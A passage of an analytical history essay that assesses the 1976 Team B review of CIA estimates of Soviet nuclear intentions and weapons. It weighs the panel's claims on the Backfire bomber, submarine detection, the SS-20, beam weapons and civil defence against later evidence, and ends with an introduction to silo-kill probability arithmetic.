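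That was good advice, and it meant that critics could challenge the panel's argument by finding internal Soviet texts that treated nuclear war as unwinnable. The panel acknowledged that such views had existed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader until 1964, had encouraged officers to consider whether nuclear weapons had made war mutually destructive, and the debate ran until at least the mid-1960s. But the panel attributed this to American superiority at the time, and held that the idea became heresy as Soviet prospects improved. This reasoning treated aggressive statements as evidence of what Soviet leaders really believed, while explaining moderate ones as only a product of their circumstances.

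The panel also quoted very little Soviet writing to support such a large claim. In its longest quotation, a Soviet author argues that military strategy is wholly subordinate to policy, a view most Western generals would accept. Military journals are also an uncertain guide to what political leaders believe. In any country, officers whose job is to prepare for war will write about how to win it, because an army that believes it cannot win is hard to train.

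For the most part, the panel compared Soviet military practice with American strategic theory, which made the two countries look more different than they were. It came close to noticing this when it discussed American forces. It pointed out that the United States, too, treated the ability to destroy Soviet society in retaliation as only one of several standards its nuclear forces had to meet. So American planners also prepared to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed.

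### What the panel concluded

Team B thought that the ultimate Soviet aim was a world of communist states under Moscow's authority, and that all the evidence pointed to an "undeviating" commitment to it. On nuclear forces, the final section of its report states that Soviet leaders were determined to achieve "the maximum attainable measure of strategic superiority" over the United States. It said they wanted enough superiority to leave the Americans with no effective way to retaliate. If they fell short, they meant to gain at least enough of an advantage to use their local military strength without fearing that Washington would escalate.

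The panel wrote that the Soviet leadership, after some division in the 1960s, "seems to have concluded" that it could fight and win a nuclear war. The panel believed that Soviet leaders would avoid general war if they could and preferred to win by other means, using their nuclear forces to discourage Western resistance. But it also believed they were preparing as if war were unavoidable and would be ready to strike first if it looked imminent.

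Team B saw "the possibility of a relatively short term threat cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983". It reasoned that Moscow might be tempted to act early because the build-up was expensive, people in the Soviet bloc were losing hope of better living standards, and the West might recognize the threat and reverse the trend. This reasoning fits badly with the panel's claim elsewhere that the civilian economy did not restrain Soviet strategic forces. The panel also wrote that within ten years the Soviets "may well expect to achieve" a military superiority that would allow far more aggressive policies, including direct challenges to vital Western interests.

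The panel was most confident about the claims that were hardest to check. It saw "little reasonable doubt" about Soviet determination, which nobody could observe directly, but where it gave dates, it wrote only of possibilities and expectations. The absence of a threat in 1983 would not refute a statement that the threat might have peaked by then. The claim that the Soviets wanted the "maximum attainable" advantage is also hard to refute. A huge force would fit it, and so would a modest one, since that might be all they could attain. Only evidence that they had turned down an advantage within their reach would count against the claim.

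### Caution, treaties and shelters

Team B agreed that Moscow had been prudent in crises and had generally withdrawn from confrontations with the United States, "even at the price of some humiliation". It attributed this caution to military inferiority, and warned that the caution would disappear as the inferiority did. Restraint before 1976 therefore could not count against aggressive intentions, since a weak aggressor and a contented power would both have held back. But the panel had predicted what the Soviets would do once they were strong, so restraint after 1976 could count against such intentions.

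The panel thought Soviet leaders were already becoming less cautious. It cited their threat to intervene alone in the Middle East in October 1973 and their support for one side in Angola's civil war. Neither example is strong evidence. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent his threat after Israel had violated a UN ceasefire. According to the notes in the National Institute for Public Policy's reprint, he wrote that Moscow would have to consider acting alone if the Americans would not join it. In Angola the Soviets faced no American troops. Soviet leaders took their most dangerous gamble of the period in 1962, when they put missiles in Cuba while the United States had a large nuclear lead. If weakness made them cautious, they should have been most careful then.

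Arms control was equally hard to use as evidence against Team B's argument. The panel regarded détente and SALT as ways for Moscow to compete, since they would reassure Americans, weaken those who wanted more defence spending, and bring in Western capital and technology. It denied that Soviet interest in the talks conflicted with the Soviet build-up. The panel wrote that Moscow would accept only agreements that left it free to go on gaining. By that reasoning, a treaty that stopped a promising Soviet programme ought to have counted as contrary evidence. But the panel added that even when an agreement appeared to redirect Soviet spending, this "almost certainly" reflected decisions that Moscow might have taken anyway, which allowed the panel to explain away almost any concession.

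The ABM Treaty was the obvious difficulty for the panel's argument, because Moscow appeared to accept mutual assured destruction by signing it. The panel suggested that Moscow feared losing a race with superior American technology and signed to stop it. The Soviets then put more effort into civil defence, where a disciplined population gave a government the advantage. This explanation is quite plausible, but the panel also needed evidence that Soviet leaders did not dread nuclear war, since a government that dreads it can still sign a treaty for its own advantage.

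Team B also drew on Soviet civil defence. It cited blast shelters, evacuation drills and a 1969 Soviet manual's claim that preparations could hold losses to 5 to 8 percent of the urban population. It reasoned that nobody who accepted mutual assured destruction would pay for such measures, so the Soviets must be preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. The first half of the inference is fair, since a government that spends heavily on shelters has not accepted leaving its people defenceless. The second half does not follow, because a government that expects to be attacked, or merely thinks war is possible, would build shelters too.

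Protected command posts are weaker evidence still, because a country that intends only to retaliate also needs commanders who can survive a first strike and give the order. American intelligence had identified over 700 Soviet facilities hardened against nuclear attack, and the panel took them as clear evidence of a desire for a war-fighting capability rather than mutual deterrence. The panel itself quoted a 1973 CIA study that explained Soviet programmes as a means of absorbing an American attack and returning a devastating blow. It cited the passage as an example of analysts ignoring offensive purposes, but did not show why the explanation was wrong.

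The panel treated even its failure to find a new Soviet anti-submarine system as a sign that there might be one, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) later pointed out.

### Taking the programmes together

Team B had a good answer to the complaint that each of these signs was ambiguous. It argued that the estimators had missed the cumulative effect of the Soviet programmes because they examined each one in isolation and found that it was not decisive.

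Probability theory supports this, within limits. Suppose ten Soviet programmes are each 1.5 times as likely if Moscow wants to win a nuclear war as if it wants only to deter one. Each programme alone is weak evidence, but if the ten are independent, their ratios multiply to about 58. An analyst who started at even odds should then be about 98% sure that Moscow wants to win, while one who dismissed each programme as inconclusive would still be at even odds.

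Each programme adds evidence only if it favours one explanation and is independent of the others. If a hardened command post is equally likely under either explanation, its likelihood ratio is 1, and ten such observations still multiply to 1. The readings are not independent if they all depend on the same prior belief. The panel used Soviet doctrine to interpret the shelters as preparation for war, and then called the civil defence effort "an unmistakable clue" to Soviet doctrine. Someone who reasons this way can keep adding programmes without learning anything new about what Moscow wants.

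### Aims without chances of success

Team B said at the start of its report that it would concentrate on what the Soviets were striving for "without trying to assess their chances of success", and would mention American forces only for perspective. It later conceded that the Soviets were running into many difficulties and that the record of their grand strategy was often spotty.

It is reasonable to study aims separately from prospects, but here doing so left out the point in dispute. In the 1975 estimate, the agencies had already accepted that the Soviets would try for strategic dominance, including the ability to disarm the United States with a first strike, "if they thought they could achieve it". The agencies doubted that Soviet leaders thought they could. Both sides therefore agreed that Soviet leaders would like superiority, but disagreed about whether those leaders considered it feasible.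 Working out what was feasible would have been one of the best ways to judge what Soviet planners thought feasible, since they could do the same calculations.

The panel did not keep to its limit either. It recognised the "overwhelming gravity" of the question of success and judged that the Soviets rated their own chances higher than ever before. This was technically a statement about Soviet beliefs, but a president who read that Moscow expected superiority within ten years could easily have taken it for a forecast. In the section on civil defence, the panel assessed the chances of success directly. It saw no reason to believe that, if current efforts continued, the Soviets would fail to hold their casualties to an acceptable level and keep their political system intact. That judgement depends on how many American warheads would arrive.

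In a CIA note of 27 January 1977, an official who had advised the panel the previous September complained that it had not described how the Soviets thought a nuclear war would go, from the first exchange to victory. Nor had it defined the superiority they wanted, or asked whether any of the agencies' projections of future Soviet forces would provide it. With a theory of victory, analysts could have used it to test roughly how the projected forces would perform. Without one, the official wrote, the panel had avoided the Soviet planner's own problem of turning "an appetite for superior military power into the real thing".

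The official had given the panel a list of twelve themes to address, including the economic burden of the build-up and political disputes in Moscow, and thought it had covered only a few. The official had also heard that when the two teams met, the panel dismissed the agencies' work on Soviet disagreements about nuclear strategy. This account is second-hand, but it concerns the kind of soft data that Team B accused the estimators of neglecting. In fairness to the panel, the official added in the note that a poorly supported case might still be correct.

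### The staff review of February 1977

The draft review by the Director's staff, dated 14 February 1977 and since released by the CIA, addressed five of Team B's charges.

| Team B's charge | The reviewers' finding |
|---|---|
| The estimators neglected soft data | True of the later 1960s; work revived in the 1970s, but slowly, because expertise had withered |
| They engaged in mirror-imaging | True of missile forces and, to a degree, of civil defence and the limits set by cost; untrue of anti-submarine warfare and directed-energy weapons such as lasers |
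| They judged each weapons programme in isolation | Largely true, partly because officials wanted a separate estimate for each force |
| They compared American and Soviet strength without supporting analysis | True of about half the comparisons in several recent estimates |
| They played down the build-up for reasons of policy | Rejected |

On missile forces, the reviewers credited Team B with a point of substance as well as method. They wrote that the estimators had believed Moscow was committed to assured destruction and so content with rough parity. Soft data available at the time showed that the Soviets had considered that doctrine under Khrushchev and discarded it in the mid-1960s. If analysts had read the Soviet texts in which officers treated missiles as an extension of artillery, they would have been more ready to expect Moscow to want superiority. This supports Team B's view that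 Moscow wanted more than equality. It does not establish that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war, and the reviewers did not claim that it did.

The reviewers rejected the charge of mirror-imaging in two cases. In both, they found that the estimators disagreed with Team B but had discussed how Soviet and American approaches differed, and had reached their conclusions by analysis. The panel had not looked for evidence of this.

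The reviewers also explained why the agencies had written so little of value about Soviet purposes. Few analysts knew the Soviet Union well, and those who did seldom had time to read deeply. The officials they served wanted hard facts, and the State Department and the National Security Council staff had expressed no interest in the agencies' views on Soviet policy. This explanation shifts some of the blame from the estimators' outlook to the people they worked for. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later agreed that the 1976 estimate discussed Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful, but it found that military hardware dominated Team B's report as well.

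The reviewers were least convincing in answering Team B's charge that the estimates served policy. They found it difficult to accept "implicit collusion" with policymakers, and argued that the low missile forecasts of the 1960s came from ordinary analysis of factors such as how long a deployment programme had already run and how soon its missiles would be obsolete. They thought Team B had stopped suspecting bias in the 1970s only because it liked the conclusions better, even though the estimators' methods had not clearly changed. But Team B still suspected bias, and had described part of the 1975 estimate as a "superficial apologia for SALT II".

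The reviewers also did not answer Team B's best evidence of bias. In 1967 the estimators had expected economic pressures to restrain Soviet missile defences. They played this argument down in 1968 and had dropped it by 1971. Team B noticed that these changes followed shifts in American policy on missile defence and arms control, with no apparent new evidence to explain them, and called this a strong circumstantial case for political influence. The timing is suspicious, but policy and estimates can change together because both respond to the same events. Team B itself wrote that it could not show that anyone had directed the judgements, and thought it more likely that the drafters were simply aware of what was at stake.

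The reviewers accepted much of Team B's criticism and called its report a disturbing portrayal of the intelligence record. But they found the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic", and regretted that the panel had not built a documented alternative from the evidence it shared with the estimators. Pipes and his colleagues on Team B had recommended a higher standard for the agencies, under which an estimate would set out the reasonable interpretations of the evidence, discuss the case for and against each, and assess how likely each was. The panel itself did this for a few weapons, but not for Soviet intentions.

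Not everyone on the staff thought this was damaging. In a CIA memorandum of 18 February 1977, a senior official replied that he would have signed the Team B report, and disclosed that he had written most of the Air Force footnotes it praised. But he conceded that the report was less well documented than he would have liked, and blamed this mainly on lack of time. He wanted the Director to appoint a group, almost certainly including outside scholars, to study Soviet grand strategy properly and separate what the agencies knew from what they thought and what they could only guess.

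## Team B's claims about particular weapons and what was later found

The middle part of Team B's report consists of ten short papers on Soviet weapons and defences, which the members divided among themselves by expertise. According to Pipes, each paper was to set out the evidence, the CIA's interpretation of it and possible alternatives. In its foreword to the papers, the panel called them representative of the developments on which it based its conclusions about Soviet objectives, so errors in the papers weaken those conclusions.

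Unlike the panel's statements about intentions, many of the claims in these papers could be checked within about ten years by counting aircraft or visiting a laboratory.

### The Backfire bomber

The Backfire was a supersonic bomber with swing wings. In late 1976 the Soviet Union had a little over 20 of them, at two bases. In NIE 11-3/8-75 and earlier estimates, the agencies generally judged that the Backfire's main job was to attack NATO and China, and they expected Moscow to keep only a small force of intercontinental bombers. The key judgements of NIE 11-3/8-75 reached President Ford with the CIA's *President's Daily Brief* (1975) of 24 November. The Backfire's role mattered for SALT because a bomber that could attack the United States might count against the Soviet allowance of long-range weapons. In *NSC Meeting*, talking points prepared for Ford as his national security adviser, Brent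 Scowcroft (1975) named the Backfire and how to limit cruise missiles as the two key problems in the negotiations.

Much of the argument was about the bomber's radius, the distance it could fly to a target and still return to base. The copy of Team B's report that the CIA released contains four different figures for flight without refuelling.

| Source of the figure | Radius in nautical miles |
|---|---|
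| Brezhnev, speaking to Ford | About 1,600 |
| New CIA study, 1976 | 1,850–2,100 |
| General Trusov, a Soviet arms negotiator | 2,160 |
| Most American agencies | About 2,800 |

Brezhnev gave his figure indirectly, telling Ford that the Backfire had half the range of the Bison, an older bomber whose radius the Americans put at 3,200 nautical miles. The CIA based its figure on an analysis of 12 Backfire flights. New York is about 4,000 nautical miles from Moscow, so by any of these figures a Backfire could bomb it only by refuelling, starting from a much closer base, or flying a one-way mission.

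Team B thought the dispute over the Backfire's range mattered little because the bomber could be refuelled in flight. Every Backfire that American intelligence had seen carried a refuelling probe, and some had practised using it. The panel estimated that two refuellings would give even the shortest-ranged version a radius of more than 3,000 nautical miles. It also compared the Backfire with the American FB-111, which the US Air Force called a strategic bomber because it planned to refuel the aircraft on the way to Soviet targets. The FB-111's unrefuelled radius was shorter than even the lowest estimate for the Backfire. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* later made the same argument about refuelling. It added that in 1969 Soviet negotiators had themselves defined as strategic any weapon that could strike the other country's homeland, wherever it started from.

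This is a fair argument about what the aircraft could do, but the United States could rely on refuelling because it had some 600 tankers, while the Soviet Union had no sizeable tanker fleet. If 250 Backfires each had to refuel twice, and each tanker could manage two refuellings, the attack would need 250 tankers. The panel listed the lack of tankers as evidence for the official view, along with the crews' limited practice at refuelling, the short missions they flew, and the absence of flights to Arctic bases such as Anadyr. It replied that the Soviets were working on a tanker version of the Il-76 transport and could convert another large transport fairly quickly.

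In 1954 American estimators had also expected the Soviets to use tankers to extend the range of their medium bombers, and had forecast far too many tankers. Garthoff notes that the Soviet Air Force then had no experience of aerial refuelling.

Team B also asked why Moscow would want the Backfire for use near Soviet borders when it was already building about five Fencers a month. The Fencer was a smaller aircraft, better suited than the Backfire to attacking NATO's airfields and nuclear stores. But in another of the ten papers, the panel wrote that in Soviet thinking about these regional forces "greater numbers are always better". If the Soviets did think this way, a surplus of bombers facing Europe was not evidence that some of them were meant for America.

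The panel forecast that the Soviet Union would have built perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, and thought that expanding the factory might allow even more. The journalist Fareed Zakaria later put the number in 1984 at 235. To go from about 20 aircraft to 500 in that time, the factory would have had to build more than 65 a year. In 1979 Brezhnev confirmed to President Carter that the rate was 30 a year and promised not to raise it. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have had a total of about 240 by early 1984. It took until the early 1990s to build almost 500.

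Brezhnev was describing the existing rate, and the panel had written that arms agreements would not constrain Soviet programmes that mattered to Moscow. Both points count against the possible defence that diplomacy kept the number down.

The Soviet air force and navy used the Backfire mainly against targets in Europe, in Asia and at sea, as the estimators had expected. Later models flew without refuelling probes, and Russian figures for their range, about 7,000 kilometres, imply a radius of roughly 1,900 nautical miles. That radius falls within the estimates in the CIA study that Team B had treated with suspicion. The estimators were wrong on one point. In November 1975 they had seen no sign of a new Soviet tanker, but a tanker version of the Il-76 entered service in small numbers in the 1980s. As late as 1987, the Pentagon's yearly survey, *Soviet Military Power*, listed the Backfire among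 the aircraft that gave Moscow the ability to attack the United States.

### Anti-submarine warfare

An attacker must find the other side's missile submarines to prevent them from retaliating. The agencies first discussed Soviet efforts to hunt American missile submarines in a 1971 estimate. They described a vigorous research programme but admitted that they knew too little about its direction. They estimated that the Soviets spent about 3% of their military and space budget on anti-submarine warfare, not counting research, which the agencies could not measure. In every estimate up to 1975, they judged that the Soviets would not be able to find enough of the submarines in the open ocean. NIE 11-3/8-75 gave the Soviets "little potential" for success in the next ten years.

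Navies usually find submarines by listening for them. The Soviet Union was behind in this technology, and from the mid-1960s it put great effort into other methods. Its scientists studied the wakes and underwater waves that submarines leave, the disturbances they cause in the earth's magnetic field, and the use of radar and lasers. Team B cited a broad study of this work that the US Navy sponsored in 1974 and a DIA study of wakes and waves from July 1976. Team B argued that the agencies had plenty of information but too few people able to understand it, and that American experts had dismissed the methods as unsound.

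Despite all this effort, nobody had seen a working system. In the text that the CIA released, the panel called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more within a few years.

This reasoning treats the lack of evidence for a system as evidence that it exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the Soviets have a secret system, and that such a system would have a 60% chance of escaping notice. Out of 100 such situations, the analyst would see nothing in 92, including 12 in which a system exists but stays hidden and 80 in which there is none. An analyst who sees nothing should therefore lower the estimate from 20% to 12 divided by 92, or about 13%. Even if the Soviets could hide a system perfectly, the estimate would stay at 20% rather than rise.

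The size of the research programme was a good reason to start with a 20% chance that the system existed instead of, say, 5%. But the panel should have lowered that figure when no system was found. Instead it treated the lack of results as a sign of a threat, just as it would have treated a discovery, so the search could not help it judge whether the threat was real. The simplest explanation for the missing system was that the detection methods did not work well enough, since submarines leave faint traces and the sea is full of other disturbances.

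Team B retreated somewhat at the end of the paper. It wrote that nobody could forecast Soviet success "with any assurance whatever" until experts with no stake in the outcome had reviewed all the evidence, much of which the Navy kept under strict control. It was certain only that the chances were "not zero, as the current NIE implies". The estimators had said that the potential was little, not that it was zero. Still, the request for a review was sensible. Ten years is a long time over which to rule out advances in a technology that American analysts admitted they did not understand, and a mistake would have endangered the force on which retaliation depended.

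The panel also wondered whether the estimators were confident for policy reasons, since a gloomier forecast would have threatened the American submarine programme. The Director's staff later rejected that suspicion.

The official estimate was right about the Soviet ability to track missile submarines. The ten years covered by the forecast ended in 1985, and no Soviet system that could track them across the open ocean has been found. In 1980 the Federation of American Scientists described American submarines as already highly invulnerable and pointed instead to the great strength of American forces for hunting Soviet submarines.

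### The SS-20 and its conversion

The SS-20 was a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could reach targets across Europe and much of Asia. Most American analysts thought it would replace two older missiles with the same targets, the SS-4 and the SS-5. It shared its first two stages with the SS-16, an intercontinental missile with a third stage and a range of 5,000 nautical miles. The agencies expected the SS-16 to replace 60 older missiles in silos, and thought Moscow had probably decided to give up the mobile version if the two countries agreed on SALT II.

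Team B worried that the Soviets could secretly store enough third stages to convert their SS-20s in a crisis and suddenly acquire a large extra force of intercontinental missiles. The SS-20 and its three-stage version almost certainly used the same launching equipment, and a covered launcher or storage shed could hold either, so satellite images could not show which was inside. The panel noted that nobody in the agencies disputed that the conversion was feasible, and that nobody had discussed it in an estimate.

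This was a good warning. It rested on facts that both sides accepted and concerned a real difficulty in verifying a treaty, and the estimators could have dealt with it in a page or two. Discussing how likely conversion was might have reassured readers, however, because a converted SS-20 would no longer have covered its targets in Europe or Asia, where the panel believed Moscow wanted as many weapons as it could get.

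The panel went further and forecast that the SS-16 programme would "continue apace", with multiple warheads and better accuracy, and that the Soviets would hide how many components they made. But in the SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, Moscow agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. Weapons and Warfare's *Notable missile systems such as Scud, Scaleboard and Scarab* reports that the Soviets built 200 of the missiles and had about 50 of them at the Plesetsk test site until the mid-1980s, though they denied ever deploying any. The suspicion of hidden SS-16s therefore had some basis, but there were far too few to upset the nuclear balance.

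The Soviets are not known to have converted any SS-20 into an intercontinental missile. They developed new mobile intercontinental missiles in the 1980s instead. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* reported flight tests of two new solid-fuel missiles and forecast mobile versions in the middle or late 1980s. The Soviet Union later destroyed all of its SS-20s, more than 600 missiles, under a 1987 treaty. It is not known whether Soviet planners ever seriously considered conversion.

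The fate of the SS-16 also bears on Team B's claim that Moscow would accept only treaties that left it free to keep gaining. The panel considered the missile a serious threat to the balance, yet Moscow agreed by treaty to give it up. The missile may have been a disappointment, so that the Soviets gave up little, but in that case the panel had overrated it.

Team B did much better on the missile's ordinary purpose. In its paper on regional forces, it complained that the estimators had moved weapons aimed at Europe and Asia out of sight just when they were becoming more important. They had also expected those forces to shrink. In 1964 they forecast that the Soviet long-range air force would cut its medium bombers and tankers from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but it still had 650 in mid-1976. Team B added that Brezhnev had strongly impressed American negotiators by showing them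 maps of the American aircraft around Soviet borders, and that they might have been less impressed if the estimates had regularly included maps of Soviet weapons around Europe.

The panel wrote that the growth of these forces might resemble that of the Soviet ICBM force in the late 1960s. Within a few years the Soviets had deployed hundreds of SS-20s, and in 1979 the NATO countries responded by deciding to base new American missiles in Europe. By then the American agencies had given the subject more attention. In a September 1978 estimate on forces for attack around the Soviet periphery, the CIA (1978) and the other agencies also considered how shorter-range tactical forces added to Soviet capabilities for regional nuclear war.

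The SS-20 was a serious threat to America's allies. Team B recognized this in one paper, but in another it focused on the less likely danger to America itself.

### Missile defence and beam weapons

After the ABM Treaty of 1972, the estimators concluded that Moscow had become dissatisfied with conventional anti-missile systems and had lowered its goals. They saw its continuing research as largely a hedge in case the treaty collapsed. Team B noticed that the same estimate described the pace of this research both as not much reduced since the treaty and as relatively slow.

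The panel accepted that the existing system around Moscow had little strategic value, but thought the Soviets might get a useful defence by combining new mobile equipment with their thousands of anti-aircraft missiles. It cited the Air Force's dissent on the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile that the Air Force believed could also stop warheads. This reopened a 1960s dispute between the CIA and the DIA over the "Tallinn" sites, where the SA-5 was deployed. The more alarming view had already fared badly in that dispute.

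Team B was most impressed by directed-energy weapons, which would destroy a target with a laser or a beam of particles. It described the Soviet research as "of a magnitude that it is difficult to overestimate", and inferred from the expense that Soviet scientists expected success sooner than American ones did. It also thought Moscow would probably link beam weapons to its anti-satellite programme in the foreseeable future. The panel admitted that American scientists disagreed about whether such weapons could stop missiles and did not know how far the Soviets had got.

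Heavy spending is some evidence that a government hopes for success, but much weaker evidence that it is close to succeeding, because states also spend heavily on problems they never solve. The panel's reasoning about submarine hunting had the same flaw.

Several people overestimated Soviet research on particle-beam and laser weapons. George Keegan, the Air Force intelligence chief who had briefed Team B, announced in 1977 that the Soviets were developing a particle-beam weapon at a site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The site later proved to be a test centre for nuclear rocket engines. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon thought the Soviets might well be testing lasers for use against ballistic missiles by the end of the decade.

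In July 1989 Soviet officials let a group of American scientists, members of Congress and journalists visit the laser site at Sary Shagan, also in Kazakhstan, which the Pentagon had described as a possible anti-satellite weapon. The visitors, among them the physicist Frank von Hippel, found lasers suited to tracking objects in space. The strongest produced about 20 kilowatts, roughly a hundredth of the power of the main American laser for weapons research. A visit to one site, on the hosts' terms, could not rule out a weapon elsewhere. But no working Soviet beam weapon against missiles has come to light since, even though the Soviet state has collapsed and many of its weapons scientists have spoken freely.

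Team B was right that the Soviets had not given up on missile defence. They modernised the system around Moscow with new interceptors and built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 violated the ABM Treaty. But they did not extend their defences to the rest of the country, and the Moscow system stayed within the treaty's limit of 100 launchers. The panel's formal claim was only that the evidence did not support "an indisputable conclusion" that the Soviets had lost interest. That was correct, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could have made such a conclusion indisputable.

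### Civil defence

Between 1966 and 1974 the estimators did not mention Soviet civil defence in the summaries of their estimates, which were all that most policymakers read. In 1974 they gave it one sentence, judging that it could not prevent "massive casualties and the breakdown of the economic structure". In the body of the estimates they referred to public apathy and to the several days of warning that Soviet plans required. Team B complained that, as far as it knew, no serious study supported the 1974 judgement.

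The panel described a much larger civil defence programme, with about 50,000 staff and a chief who held the rank of deputy minister of defence. It put the cost at the equivalent of about $1 billion a year since 1970, a figure that some analysts thought too low. Satellite photographs, some of which had gone unanalysed for years, showed shelters in towns and protective work at important factories. Recent emigrants described evacuation drills.

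According to Team B, the Soviet Union aimed to keep casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million. This roughly fits the 1969 manual's figure of 5 to 8% of the urban population, or 7.5 to 12 million out of about 150 million people. The panel added that studies by the Strategic Air Command, which operated the US Air Force's bombers and ICBMs, had found the goal feasible.

Team B noted that the American government had made no concerted effort to assess the Soviet programme. This complaint was fair, but it applied equally to Team B's own expectation that the Soviets would succeed. Without such an assessment, neither the estimators nor Team B could be confident about the number of casualties. A public training manual is also a poor source for that number, because a government has to promise survival if it wants people to attend the drills.

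The CIA published a fuller assessment, *Soviet Civil Defense*, in 1978. It went further than Team B on the size of the effort, counting more than 100,000 full-time staff and calculating that the same programme would cost the United States about $2 billion a year, mostly in wages. But it found that blast shelters could hold only about 10 to 20% of the urban population. Casualties would therefore depend mainly on whether the government had time to evacuate the cities, which would take two or three days, or up to a week for the largest.

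The CIA expected well over 100 million Soviet casualties if the Soviet Union had only a few hours of warning, and low tens of millions if it had a week or more to evacuate people and protect them from fallout. Even the lower figure was above the goal Team B had thought achievable. The CIA did not believe civil defence would make Soviet leaders more willing to risk a nuclear war.

The need for warning also affects the argument about intentions. A government planning a surprise attack cannot first spend several days moving tens of millions of people out of its cities, because American satellites would see the evacuation and American commanders would put their bombers in the air and their submarines to sea. Without an evacuation, most of its people would be exposed to retaliation. Team B had listed the estimators' point about warning time as a possible sign of mirror-imaging, because American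 officials said the same about their own civil defence, but the point was true of both countries.

Nobody has tested these figures, and they depend on assumptions about which targets the Americans would choose. Team B did establish that the Soviet government had invested seriously in protecting its leaders, essential workers and some of its people, and that the estimators had paid far too little attention to this effort.

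### How many of the claims were wrong

Anne Cahn, a former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the historian John Prados concluded in *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment* (1993) that nearly all of the weapons claims had been wrong. Cahn later said that if you took most of the panel's specific allegations one by one, "they were all wrong". Garthoff reached a similar conclusion and added that when the panel wrongly corrected the official estimates, it was "always in the direction of enlarging the impression of danger and threat".

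In 2003 Pipes defended the panel by saying that it had dealt with only one problem, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and that later evidence had completely proved that it did. On this view, the number of Backfires is a side issue. But the panel chose the weapons papers to illustrate what lay behind its conclusions, and they take up about half of its report. It treated the Backfire as a sign of Soviet objectives in 1976, so the failure of its forecast for the aircraft is relevant to those conclusions.

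In his 1986 article, Pipes made a better case from the weapons themselves. He argued that Soviet air defences, anti-satellite systems, civil defence and the missile defence around Moscow showed that the Soviets had not accepted mutual assured destruction. The panel had made the same argument from shelters. Pipes also counted eleven new strategic systems that the Soviets had deployed in the 1970s, against one by the United States.

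The programmes on his list existed, but like the shelters, they are better evidence that Moscow disliked being vulnerable than that it thought it could stop being vulnerable. The ABM Treaty permitted the defence around Moscow, and the United States completed its own site in North Dakota, then closed it in 1976, judging it not worth the cost. Nor do these programmes make the forecasts about Backfires, the SS-16 or beam weapons correct, because a government can want protection without having the weapons Team B expected.

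The panel was right about the scale of Soviet civil defence, the continued research on missile defence and the build-up facing Europe, so "all wrong" is too strong. It was also right that the Soviet ICBM force was becoming much more powerful. Podvig writes in *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* that multiple warheads and large missiles allowed the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in land-based forces, though the accuracy of those missiles is a separate question.

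These successes all concern how hard the Soviets were trying. Most of the failures concern whether that effort would produce ways to find submarines, beam weapons, or a population that could survive a nuclear war. The main exception is the Backfire forecast, in which the panel exaggerated the effort itself. Team B would have made fewer mistakes if it had kept to its plan of leaving aside the Soviets' chances of success.

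Some of the errors were more excusable than others. Nobody in 1976 could be sure what Soviet research on submarine detection would produce, so it was reasonable to call for neutral experts to review the research, even though the danger never appeared. The warning that satellites could not tell an SS-20 from an SS-16 was also reasonable. It was less reasonable to treat the lack of evidence for a submarine-hunting system as a sign that one might already exist, or to expect Soviet civil defence to succeed when nobody had studied whether it could. The panel had enough information at the time to avoid both mistakes.

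| Team B's claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984 | 235 in 1984 | Wrong |
| The Backfire could attack the United States | Possible with refuelling, but Moscow never built the tanker fleet | Partly right |
| The Soviets might already have new systems for finding submarines | None known | Wrong |
| The SS-16 programme would continue apace | Moscow gave it up in SALT II; about 50 missiles at a test site | Wrong |
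| Moscow would keep the option of converting SS-20s | No known conversion; Soviet plans unknown | Undecided |
| Nuclear forces facing Europe were growing fast | Hundreds of SS-20s within a few years | Right |
| Moscow had not lost interest in missile defence | New interceptors and radars, but only one defended area | Right |
| Beam weapons would probably join the anti-satellite programme | Low-powered lasers at Sary Shagan in 1989; no weapon known | Wrong |
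| Civil defence was a much larger effort than the estimates suggested | The CIA found an even larger one in 1978 | Right |
| Civil defence could keep casualties below 10 million | Low tens of millions at best, by the CIA's calculation; never tested | Probably wrong |

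## Soviet missile accuracy and the threat to American silos

The accuracy panel, one of the two technical panels that worked alongside Team B in 1976, considered whether Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. Militarist Monitor describes its task as assessing the threat posed by Soviet missile accuracy. The main weapons at risk were about 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, which made up most of the American land-based force. American intelligence knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but was much less sure how close to a silo their warheads would land.

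### Why small errors in accuracy matter

A silo is a small target that can withstand enormous pressure, so a warhead has to explode very close to destroy it. Analysts express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads fall. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile. Analysts also need the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which an explosion would still destroy the silo. It depends on the power of the warhead and on the silo's hardness, which is the blast pressure it can survive, in pounds per square inch (psi). The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then:

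P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is one half by definition. The formula assumes that the missile works and its warheads scatter evenly around the target.

The Soviet SS-19 missile carried six warheads of about 0.4 megatons each. Against a silo hardened to 1,500 psi, a standard blast formula gives each warhead a lethal radius of about 300 metres. If half the warheads aimed at a target would land within 250 metres of it (a CEP of 250 metres), each has a 63% chance of destroying the silo. If the CEP is 400 metres, the chance falls to 32%.

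American analysts usually assumed that an attacker would aim two warheads at each silo, which would survive only if both failed. If the failures are independent, a CEP of 250 metres gives each silo about a 14% chance of surviving (0.37 × 0.37), so the attack destroys 86% of the silos. With a CEP of 400 metres, it destroys only 54%. Out of 1,000 Minutemen, about 140 would be left in the first case and about 460 in the second. The first result is close to a disarming strike, while the second leaves the United States with a large ICBM force.

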